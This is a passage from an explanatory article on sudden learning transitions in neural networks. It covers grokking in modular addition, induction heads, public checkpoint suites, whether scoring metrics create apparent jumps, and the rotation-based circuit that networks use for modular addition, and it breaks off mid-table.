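# Tracking a neural network's internal representations through a sudden learning transition

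## What is a sudden transition, and what is there to track?

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Most measures of its performance improve gradually during training, but some stay at chance level for thousands of adjustments and then rise over comparatively few. A sudden transition is a change in a measured ability that takes much less training than the plateau before it. Many papers call this a phase transition, but the looser term "sudden transition" implies nothing about physics.

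Researchers study these episodes by saving copies of the network's weights, called checkpoints, during training and examining them afterwards. They can then investigate whether anything useful was forming inside the network during the plateau, what changed at the jump, and whether the network kept changing after the ability appeared.

### A small example

Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock face with 97 hours, so 60 + 50 makes 110, which wraps round to 13. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 such sums. A researcher trains a network on perhaps 30 per cent of them and holds back the rest for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 61 is next to 60.

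In each training step, the network gives a score to each of the 97 possible answers. A loss function turns these scores into a number that is low when the right answer scores well, and the training algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to lower that number. Training loss is the loss on the training examples, and test loss is the loss on the sums held out of training. A network with low training loss but high test loss has memorised its examples, while one with low loss on both has generalised.

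The network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, between the input and the scores. The activations for a given input are the network's representation of that input, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per activation. A feature is a direction in this space along which activations vary with a recognisable property of the input. In networks that have learned modular addition, the activation along some directions depends on a number's position on a circle, so it rises and falls like a cosine as the number runs from 0 to 96. A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out a particular computation, such as combining the positions of two numbers on the circle into the position of their sum.

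Researchers test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means removing or overwriting its activity, and seeing how the network's behaviour changes. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* to a small network trained on addition modulo 113. Its performance fell to chance when they removed the few wave frequencies it relied on, and improved slightly when they removed the other 95 per cent of frequencies.

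### The two standard cases

Grokking is generalisation to unseen examples that comes long after the network has fitted its training examples. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Grokking*. They trained a two-layer transformer, a small network of the type used in today's language models, on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100 per cent in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half improved very little before step 100,000 and approached 100 per cent only near step 1,000,000. For this run they left out weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights at every step, to emphasise how late generalisation can begin.

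That example is stronger evidence of delay than of suddenness, because its figures are consistent with a rise that, on a linear scale, took up most of the run. Other set-ups show a shorter rise. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a one-hidden-layer network on addition modulo 97 for 100,000 steps. Test accuracy was below 5 per cent at step 8,000 and reached 95 per cent at about step 12,600.

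The other standard example comes from language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and learn to predict the next one. Early in training, they rely mostly on how common each token is. Then, over a short period, they begin to use earlier text to improve their predictions. For example, if a story has mentioned "Mrs Okafor", they predict that "Okafor" is likely to follow a later "Mrs". Researchers connect this improvement with induction heads. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens to the current position, and an induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it.

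The timing is fairly regular. In *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), language models began giving non-random answers to multiple-choice questions at around step 1,000, or some 2 billion tokens. That is close to the 2.5 billion tokens at which Olsson and colleagues (2022) reported that induction heads form. The match suggests a link, but several other circuits emerge in models of the same family between roughly 2 and 10 billion tokens, so timing alone cannot show that induction heads are responsible.

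### Formation, onset and settling

A report on a training run with a sudden transition should give separate timings for three stages: formation, onset and settling. Formation is the period in which training builds the internal mechanism behind the new ability. Onset is the first training step at which the behavioural measure crosses a stated threshold, such as 95 per cent test accuracy. Settling is the period after onset in which an internal measure moves to its final value.

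These changes need not all happen when accuracy jumps, because accuracy depends only on which answer has the highest score. A partly formed mechanism can raise the right answer's score while the parts of the network that memorised the training examples still push a wrong answer higher. Accuracy then stays flat even though formation is well under way. After onset, accuracy is already at its maximum, but the loss is not yet zero and training continues to change the weights.

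Nanda and colleagues found the early part of this pattern in modular addition. They derived two measures from the circuit they had identified, and both improved continuously before the network grokked. Test accuracy jumped later, during a phase they call cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorising components.

Mehendale and Chopra's run shows the later part. The table follows their single-hidden-layer network. Values are averages over 15 runs unless marked. Effective rank is a continuous estimate of how many directions a weight matrix substantially uses, here out of 128. The margin is the right answer's score minus the highest score among the wrong answers.

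| Training step | Test accuracy | Effective rank, first layer | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | below 5% | about 116 | – |
| 10,000 | 37% | 115.7 | – |
| 12,500 (just before mean onset) | approaching 95% | 115.9 | 0.105 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 115.1 (three runs) | 0.470 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 104.0 | 0.611 |

99 per cent of the total fall in effective rank came after onset. The margin more than quadrupled between steps 12,500 and 20,000, when accuracy had only a few points left to gain. Stopping the run at onset would have missed most of both changes.

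Formation and settling are both hard to identify, though. This network's hidden units became periodic before onset, which looks like formation, but Mehendale and Chopra saw the same rise in periodicity in every network that never grokked. A structure that appears during the plateau therefore does not guarantee that the ability will follow. To examine settling, they continued three runs from step 20,000 with a much smaller effective learning rate (the size of each adjustment), and effective rank did not fall at all, ending at 117.8. The final value of an internal measure can therefore depend as much on the training algorithm as on the solution the network has found.

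Architecture also affects how much a representation compresses before onset. *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026), a single-author preprint, dates onset and compression separately in several small networks. On modular arithmetic, the effective rank of the embedding, the table that turns each input symbol into activations, kept falling for at least 10,000 steps after onset, and its value at onset was three to five times its final value. In one transformer, 87 per cent of the fall was complete by onset. Adding layer normalisation alone, a standard rescaling of activations, cut that share to 25 per cent. Other measures change before the jump. Truong cites a study by Sivasankar in which a measure of the circuit's periodic structure reached its later level some 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. A claim that "the representation changed at the transition" is therefore hard to interpret unless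 it specifies which measure changed.

In language models, it is harder to separate when representations form from when performance improves, but there are signs that representations form first here too. Van der Wal and colleagues could read substantially more linguistic information from their models' activations by step 1,000 than at the start of training, while the models still did badly on a test of grammatical agreement. Readable information is weaker evidence that a representation has formed than a known circuit, because a network may carry information it does not use.

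### The correspondence problem

A network represents a feature as a direction in activation space, and training can change that direction without destroying the feature. A tool that reads the feature correctly at one checkpoint may therefore fail at the next, a problem that does not arise when studying a single finished network.

Two dimensions are enough to show it. Suppose that a layer has two activations and records two unrelated yes-or-no properties of the input, *y* and *z*, each equal to +1 or −1. At an early checkpoint the activations are

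h = (y, z).

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. To read *y* here, it only has to take the sign of the first activation, which amounts to using the weights w = (1, 0). Now let further training rotate the whole space by an angle θ:

h′ = (y cos θ − z sin θ, y sin θ + z cos θ).

The old probe then computes

w · h′ = y cos θ − z sin θ.

At 30 degrees this is 0.87*y* − 0.50*z*, which always has the same sign as *y*, so the probe is still always correct. At 60 degrees it is 0.50*y* − 0.87*z*, whose sign depends only on *z*. Since *z* is unrelated to *y*, the probe's accuracy falls to chance. The feature is still intact, since a new probe with weights w′ = (cos θ, sin θ) recovers *y* exactly, because the terms in *z* cancel and cos² θ + sin² θ = 1. If the weights of the next layer have rotated by the same angle, the network's output is also unchanged.

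In this example, the old probe's accuracy drops from 100 to 50 per cent as the angle passes 45 degrees, however slowly the feature rotates. A researcher who relied on that probe would wrongly conclude that the network had suddenly lost it, when the feature was still present and had rotated at a steady pace.

Representations do drift in real models. van der Wal and colleagues fitted probes for seven linguistic properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and measured the angle between the probes for successive checkpoints on a scale from 0 to 90 degrees. The angle grew until about step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then shrank, but it was still around 20 degrees at the end of training. It roughly followed the learning rate, so part of the movement probably reflects the size of the training steps rather than a reorganisation of what the model has learned. Separate runs differ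 in a similar way. Mehendale and Chopra found that copies of their single-hidden-layer network with different random starting weights shared a hidden representation up to a rotation.

Many methods in this field are ways to restore the correspondence between checkpoints. Researchers can fit a new tool at every checkpoint, align one checkpoint's representation space with another's before comparing them, or learn a single list of features for several checkpoints at once.

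### Public checkpoints and repeated runs

Researchers can retrain a small arithmetic network in an afternoon and save its weights as often as they like. Language models are expensive to train, and most developers who publish one release only the final weights. Research on how language models change during training therefore depends on a few public suites that include intermediate checkpoints.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) released Pythia, a suite of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights). One model of each size was trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and the other on a copy with near-duplicates removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A thousand steps cover about 2.1 billion tokens. The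 earlier suites in the paper's comparison had at most 30 checkpoints per model.

Biderman and colleagues also published tools to reconstruct which text a model saw at each step, so researchers can experiment on the training itself. In one experiment, they retrained the last 7 or 21 per cent of a run with most pronouns changed to feminine forms, and the model's measured gender bias fell. A forked run consists of two or more continuations, like the original and retrained ones here, that start from the same checkpoint and differ in one factor.

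A single training run isn't enough to tell which events are regular and which are accidents, so van der Wal and colleagues retrained five small models, ranging from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine new random seeds each. The seed determines the starting weights and which text goes into each batch. The 45 new runs add about 7,000 checkpoints. Learning followed much the same course in all but two of the 50 runs now available. In those two, both at the largest size, the loss spiked and performance dropped. It is unknown how far this consistency across seeds extends to models many times larger.

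The main source of checkpoints for larger models is the OLMo series from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *OLMo* (2024) came with more than 500 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps, and the order of the training data. For OLMo 2, the successor, Ai2 offers checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. *Olmo 3* (2025) provides checkpoints from every stage of development for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters.

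The spacing of checkpoints limits which changes can be observed. The circuits that emerge between 2 and 10 billion tokens form within the first 5,000 steps of a Pythia run, which has only five checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 5,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), which compares models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families, samples them roughly every 20 billion tokens. That is adequate for finding the order in which skills appear over a long run, but the entire window from 2 to 10 billion tokens can fall between two samples. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* partly meets the need for closer spacing, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps of a one-billion-parameter model. Ai2 made these checkpoints by rerunning training from the original starting weights, but the rerun differs from the original because large-scale training is not fully deterministic.

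### Developmental interpretability

*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, July 2023) gave a name and a research programme to the idea of studying a network through its training history. It proposed explaining trained networks one transition at a time, as developmental biology explains an organism through its growth from an embryo. Hoogland and colleagues credited Naomi Saphra and others with earlier calls to look beyond the final checkpoint, and added singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weight settings compute the same function. The theory provides measures of complexity that might detect transitions, including the one now estimated as the local learning coefficient. Their working hypothesis was that enough of a network's structure forms in phase transitions to organise the study of the whole network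 around them. They were also motivated by safety, because a method that detects structural change during training could show evaluators when and where to look, or give developers grounds to stop a run.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged several ways this could fail. Transitions might account for only a small fraction of the important structures, or occur too often for anyone to sort them. A single transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated from one another to explain the finished model together. They also conceded that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition in a single training run, and offered the link between training and their theory as a conjecture. Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the proposal, largely favourably, but saw this link as a missing piece, because the theory describes ideal Bayesian inference, which is computationally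 intractable, whereas networks learn by gradient descent. She also doubted that transitions should be central, since a theory that explained how networks generalise would matter whether or not they learn in jumps.

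## When does the transition happen, and could the metric have created it?

To find out whether something formed inside a network before a jump in ability, a researcher first needs to know when the jump happened. The estimated time depends on how they locate the jump on the training curve, how often they saved checkpoints and how the test scores answers. Some scoring rules can make steady improvement look like a jump.

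### Dating a jump from behaviour

The simplest way to date the transition is to record when accuracy passes a threshold. In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded the first step at which validation accuracy passed 90 per cent on modular addition, 97 per cent on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and 60 per cent on CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs. They set each threshold slightly below the best accuracy their networks reached, so the recorded step marks the end of the rise in accuracy.

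Another method is to find the step at which a curve changes fastest, which appears as a peak in its derivative. This needs no threshold and works on loss as well as accuracy. But most changes in a single ability are too small to produce a visible peak in a language model's overall loss. Even the formation of induction heads causes only a small bump, so researchers also track narrower quantities such as the in-context learning score, which measures how much earlier text improves the model's predictions.

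Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted a curve to the whole rise:

A(t) = a · erf(s(t − t\*)) + b

Here A(t) is accuracy at time t, and erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The fit gives the jump time t\*, when accuracy is halfway up, and the sharpness s. The constant a is half the height of the rise, and b is the accuracy at its midpoint, so both are ½ when accuracy goes from 0 to 100 per cent. (The paper's general formula makes a twice as large, but its experiments use the values here.) The slope is steepest at t\*, at 2as/√π. One noisy checkpoint affects a fitted curve less than it affects a threshold date, and a poor fit suggests that the rise is not S-shaped.

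These methods can give quite different dates. In Mehendale and Chopra's modular addition runs, average accuracy was 37 per cent at step 10,000 and reached 95 per cent at about step 12,600. An error function drawn through those two points has its midpoint near step 10,400 and bends upwards most strongly near step 9,100, where accuracy is 16 per cent. The same transition could therefore be dated to step 9,100, 10,400 or 12,600. The dates probably differ less within a single run, because averaging over runs that jump at different times stretches the curve.

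Miller and colleagues also fitted their curve to training accuracy to compare its rise with that of test accuracy. They did this for a linear model learning to imitate another linear model, and for a two-layer network learning whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. In both cases, test accuracy rose more gradually when it lagged further behind training accuracy, so a long delay does not indicate that the transition will be sharp.

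### How checkpoint spacing limits the date

If accuracy is 40 per cent at step 4,000 and 97 per cent at step 5,000, an onset defined as 95 per cent accuracy lies between those steps. In a Pythia run, that leaves the onset uncertain by about 2.1 billion tokens. We can also infer little about sharpness from the two checkpoints, since accuracy could be the same at both whether the rise took 1,000 steps or ten. Fitting both a jump time and a sharpness requires at least two checkpoints within the rise.

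Researchers can log accuracy during training far more often than they can practically save all the weights. As a result, they may be able to date a change in accuracy to within ten steps but an internal change only to within a thousand. They can safely claim that the internal change came first only if the gap between the two dates exceeds their combined uncertainty. To reduce that uncertainty, researchers can rerun the relevant stretch of training and save more often, or choose checkpoints by how much activations have changed instead of at equal intervals.

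### How a scoring rule can create a jump

The best-known challenge to sudden transitions comes from research on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it from the smaller models' performance. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

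Their argument starts from the loss per token, which tends to fall smoothly as models grow. If the loss on the correct token is ℓ, the model gives that token a probability of p = e^(−ℓ), which also changes smoothly. Now suppose that an answer is n tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If errors on different tokens are independent, the chance of earning the point is pⁿ. For a ten-token answer, this gives:

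| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

As accuracy on single tokens rises, the number of wrong tokens falls proportionally, but the all-or-nothing score stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. The same arithmetic applies to training time as to model size. A network whose accuracy on single tokens improved steadily during training would seem to be stuck and then to learn the task quickly.

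The argument depends heavily on the assumption that token errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but point out that the resulting curves resemble the published ones. If every answer were instead either entirely right or entirely wrong, the all-or-nothing score would equal the accuracy on single tokens, and the metric would cause no distortion. Real models presumably fall between these two cases.

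Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. A model gets a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If a wrong option has a probability of 40 per cent, the score for that question stays at zero while the correct option rises from 10 to 30 per cent, then rises to one when the correct option overtakes the wrong one. Small test sets make the apparent jump sharper, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on 100 questions.

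Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy seemed to jump as model size increased when answers had four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of token changes needed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large public collection of language-model tests. Over 92 per cent of the abilities that annotators had labelled emergent there appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple choice. BIG-Bench often scores one task in several ways, so how common those metrics are doesn't fully explain the pattern.

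The choice of metric can also produce grokking. In the linear model that Miller and colleagues used, an example counts as correct once its squared error is below 10⁻¹⁰. Late in training the loss falls roughly exponentially, with no jump. The formula linking loss to accuracy gives an accuracy of 8 per cent at a loss of 10⁻⁸, 68 per cent at 10⁻¹⁰ and 99.8 per cent at 10⁻¹¹. Most of the improvement in loss therefore happens while accuracy is still close to zero, and the cut-off causes the late rise in accuracy.

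### Which jumps survive a change of metric

Other cases of grokking are harder to attribute to the metric. The answer to a modular addition problem is a single token, so errors cannot compound across tokens. Accuracy may still rise faster than the network improves, because it changes only when the correct answer's score overtakes the others. But as Hu and colleagues describe, validation loss also drops sharply in these tasks, and loss has no such threshold. The choice of metric can therefore change when the transition appears to happen, but it did not create the transition.

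Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed reply for language models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested checkpoints on 12 sets of questions. Performance on eight of these improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in English and Chinese, all three models stayed at chance until their training loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved.

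Du and colleagues repeated the two exam tests with continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option showed the same turning point. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities given to all the options, began to improve earlier, but only because the models became less confident in wrong answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25 per cent scores (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, and the models did no better than this before the turning point. A continuous metric can therefore improve while a model still performs no better than chance.

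Du and colleagues found a turning point, though, not a sudden rise. Performance climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, and they plotted it against loss instead of training time. Their checkpoints were about 43 billion tokens apart, so they could not have distinguished a gradual start from an abrupt one within that span. The value of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model tokenizes it, so it does not carry over to other models.

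*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random seed. Some runs learned to add numbers longer than those in their training data and others did not, with few in between. To check whether exact match had created this split, the study replaced it with the highest loss on any single token of the answer. Like exact match, this measure penalizes an answer for even one bad token, but it has no cut-off. The runs still fell into two groups. This is good evidence for two distinct outcomes, but it does not show how quickly any one run moved from failure to success.

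*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) follows change over training and reports sudden, simultaneous changes in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary. It interprets these as a real reorganisation of the model. The agreement would be more convincing if the measures were independent, but a model that starts using new words will probably change its average word length too. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), argues that the choice of metric doesn't explain the results on some tasks in the original dispute, such as modular arithmetic and translation into the phonetic alphabet.

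The scoring rule is therefore a good explanation for jumps in exact match on long answers and for many jumps on multiple-choice tests, particularly when the test is small. It does not explain sharp falls in loss or a split between runs that persists under a continuous measure. Smooth change inside the network does not show whether the metric created the jump. The circuit in Nanda and colleagues' network formed gradually, but anyone using the network would still have noticed the jump in accuracy.

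### Small transitions inside a smooth loss

Averaging can hide jumps, just as scoring rules can create them. Suppose a model learns 100 skills one after another, and each takes 100 steps and contributes equally to its loss. The average loss falls in a straight line for 10,000 steps, although the model learns each skill abruptly. The line would look the same if the model had learned all 100 skills gradually and in parallel over those 10,000 steps.

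Plotting the loss on each example separately helps, but one example may draw on several skills. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, therefore divided the loss by direction of movement in weight space as well as by example. Their method, POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), has five steps:

1. At regular intervals in training, find the direction in weight space along which the loss curves most sharply, ignoring directions already on the list. In mathematical terms, this is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Drop any direction along which average loss rises over training, since these mostly reflect oscillation.
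2. For each example x and direction b, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along b. This is roughly ⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩, the slope of the example's loss along b times the distance the weights moved along b, plus a small correction for curvature. With a slope of −0.3 and a movement of 0.1, the loss on that example fell by about 0.03.
3. Add up these contributions over training to get one curve for each example and direction.
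4. For each direction, group examples whose curves have similar shapes, leaving out outliers and examples whose loss rises along that direction.
5. Date the "breakthrough" in each curve by finding where its slope changes most. A group has a hidden breakthrough if the average date falls after the overall loss has flattened out.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first applied POLCA to a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer is a separate token, and some digits require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, but not the carries. The table shows the highest share of carries in any group and the share of groups with a hidden breakthrough after step 1,000. Loss change allocation, an older method, attributes changes in loss to individual weights.

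| Method | Highest share of carries in a group | Groups with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss curves | 51% | 0% |
| Loss change allocation | 79% | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97% | 35.5% |

Dividing the loss by direction clearly helps to find the carries, and random directions work nearly as well as carefully chosen ones. But the hidden breakthroughs almost disappear with random directions.

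POLCA's breakthrough dates also call for caution, because each one marks the point where a curve's slope changes most. Even a gradual curve has such a point, so the date isn't evidence that anything sudden happened. The published formula also finds the largest upward change in slope, which on a falling loss curve is the end of a drop, not its start. Unless the code reverses the sign, some breakthroughs dated after step 1,000 may have begun before that step.

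In a second experiment, Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. For 22 of the 26 directions they kept, they could describe at least one group of examples with a simple grammatical pattern. One group consisted of places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Several groups changed suddenly along one direction while their ordinary loss stayed smooth. POLCA can therefore find candidate events during training, but these sudden changes do not show that the model's ability on those examples jumped, because movement in other directions may have offset them.

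The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints. For the arithmetic experiment, the paper's text gives an interval of 20 steps, but its table of settings gives 5. The Wikipedia experiment used an interval of 200 steps, a fifth of the regular spacing in Pythia. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect wider spacing, which may be unavoidable for large models, to make groups harder to find.

### Splitting a run into phases

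Hu and colleagues divided training into phases using statistics of the weights, not accuracy or loss. For each checkpoint they computed 14 statistics, such as the weights' average size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a sequence of observations comes from a system moving between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values for the 14 statistics and its own probabilities of moving to each of the other states. The fitted model assigns every checkpoint to a state, which gives a map of the routes that different runs take through training.

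For modular addition, Hu and colleagues fitted the model to runs with 40 different seeds. Every run started in one state, where it memorised the training examples, and ended in another, where loss was low. The fastest runs went directly from the first to the second, while slower runs passed through one or two states in between. The direct route involved a moderate fall in the overall size of the weights, and the slower routes began with a smaller or larger fall. When they added layer normalisation and reduced the number of examples per training step, the network learned about 30 times faster and every run took the same route.

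Hu and colleagues called a state a detour if some runs skipped it and if time spent there was associated with converging later. On modular addition, the share of checkpoints in each state accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in convergence time. Some of that relationship is unavoidable, because a run that converges late spends more of its time in the earlier states. Hu and colleagues say explicitly that they were not forecasting convergence from the early part of a run.

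A hidden Markov model has to assign each checkpoint to a state, so it will divide even a gradual process into separate states. A boundary between two states is therefore not evidence of a sudden transition. On CIFAR-100, for example, learning was smooth, but every run still passed through the same sequence of states as its weights steadily grew. The method is more useful for comparing runs and suggesting which checkpoints to examine more closely than for proving that something changed abruptly.

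### What a trustworthy date needs

The date of a transition means little unless the report also gives the measure, the threshold or fitting method, the score that guessing would achieve, and the number of test questions. The report should give the date as an interval between the last checkpoint below the threshold and the first above it. On a noisy curve, a single crossing may be chance, so the report should also state whether the measure stayed above the threshold afterwards. If the measure is all-or-nothing, the report should include a continuous measure of the same answers and the value that a model with no knowledge of the task would get on it.

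Hu and colleagues recommend using many seeds because only a few of their modular addition runs learned quickly, and a small sample could have missed them. Researchers should identify when the transition happens in each run before averaging, because averaging runs that transition at different times can make the change look more gradual than it was.

An adequate report of an imaginary experiment might read: "In the median run of ten, exact-match accuracy on 2,000 unseen sums rose from 61 per cent at step 12,000 to 96 per cent at step 12,500 and stayed above 95 per cent. In the other runs, the rise began between step 10,500 and step 15,000. In the median run, loss on the same sums fell fastest between steps 11,000 and 11,500." From this, another researcher could tell whether an internal change at step 11,800 came before, during or after the transition.

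## What happens inside a network that groks modular addition?

Once researchers know when a jump happened, they can ask what training was doing to the network during the plateau before it. Training may have changed the weights without direction until they reached a solution by chance, or it may have been building the solution gradually while accuracy and loss were too coarse to show the progress.

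### Hidden progress

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested these two possibilities on a task that gives no partial credit. The input is a string of n numbers, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them, for example 3 out of 50. The input doesn't show which three matter, and a guess that has two of the three positions right is no more accurate than a coin toss. Most of their networks stayed near chance for a long time and then learned the task quickly.

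None of a million trials finished almost immediately, as a few would have if training were a random search with the same small chance of success at every step. Finishing times also depended far more on the starting weights than on the examples drawn during training, which would be odd if success came from chance events.

The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, offers a better explanation. In a small example, the input is a string of five numbers, two of which determine the right answer, and a single neuron starts with all its weights at 1. Under a simple loss that rewards agreement with the right answer, averaged over all 32 possible inputs, the first step raises each of the two relevant weights by 0.19 times the learning rate and lowers each of the other three by 0.06 times the learning rate. The neuron still cannot solve the task, but its relevant weights are now larger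 than the others, and later steps can widen the gap. Barak and colleagues prove that a similar gap exists for longer strings. They have measurements but no proof for random starting weights, which most networks use.

They also looked for a number that would reveal this progress while the loss stayed flat, and chose the largest change in any weight since the start of training. It grew gradually through the plateau, and it behaved differently when they trained a network on random answers. They call this kind of number a progress measure. It must be computed from the network's internals, change gradually while a mechanism forms, and predict how long the network will take to succeed. Researchers can use the largest weight change to detect that a mechanism is forming, but not to identify the mechanism.

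### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism, then derived their measures from it. Their main network is a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It learned addition modulo 113 from 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, with weight decay set to 1. Every training step used all the training sums, so a step here is the same as an epoch, which is one full pass through the training examples.

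The network adds numbers by adding angles. Choose a whole number k, which sets the frequency, and let w = 2πk/113. The number a then corresponds to the angle wa on a circle. An angle of 113w is a whole number of turns, so a sum that passes 113 comes back to the right place and needs no separate step for wrapping round. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The embedding table turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
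2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these values and combine the products:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc).
   Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for any given c, this is only a weighted sum of the two values from step 2.
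4. The network adds up the results for several frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

Step 2 is the hard part because it requires multiplication, and most of a transformer's operations add their inputs. Attention does much of the multiplying. A head's attention to each of the two numbers varies as a wave in a and b, and the strength of that attention multiplies the information the head carries forward, which is also a wave. Two of the four heads compute products this way, while the other two mainly make the embeddings larger.

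An ordinary clock is small enough to work through by hand. Take 9 + 7, which makes 16 and wraps round to 4. With k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 7 is at 210. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and −0.5 for 7. Step 2 gives

cos(w(a+b)) = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × (−0.5) = −0.5
sin(w(a+b)) = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87.

These are the cosine and sine of 120 degrees, which is four o'clock. In step 3, the answer 4 scores (−0.5)² + (0.87)² = 1. The answer 3, at 90 degrees, scores −0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. The right answer wins, but by only 0.13. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, widens the lead:

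| Hours between c and the right answer | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| 6 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The highest-scoring wrong answer is now one point behind the right one. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five key frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, for the same reason. At k = 14, an answer that is eight too high scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. At k = 35, that answer scores −0.990, so the two frequencies together rule it out.

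A network can contain waves that it does not use, so periodic activations alone would be weak evidence for this account. Replacing parts of the network with the formulas is a stricter test. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with that sum cut the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Most of what the formula leaves out is therefore noise for this task. Removing the key frequencies cuts performance to chance, so the network depends on these waves.

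### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Once a researcher knows which waves the finished network uses, they can measure how strong those waves were at each point in training. Both of Nanda and colleagues' measures start with the network's scores for all 113 × 113 inputs. A Fourier transform rewrites those scores as a sum of waves in a and b. The researcher then deletes some of the waves and computes the loss from the rest.

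Restricted loss measures how well the network would perform if its output contained only the waves that the circuit produces at the key frequencies, plus a constant. When restricted loss falls, the circuit has become better at identifying the right answer, even if the rest of the network's output still outweighs the circuit's.

To compute excluded loss, Nanda and colleagues do the opposite. They delete the waves at the key frequencies, keep everything else, and measure the loss on the training sums only. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so deleting five barely affects them, and a network that has only memorised its examples has a low excluded loss. A fall early in training is therefore a sign of memorisation. A later rise, unlike a rise in ordinary loss, is a sign of progress, because it means that the network's answers to the training sums have come to depend on the circuit.

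It helps to have both measures because they track different things. Restricted loss could fall while the network still relied on memorisation for its training examples, and weaker memorisation could raise excluded loss even if the circuit worked poorly by itself.

### Three phases

In Nanda and colleagues' main run, the measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
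|---|---|---|---|---|---|
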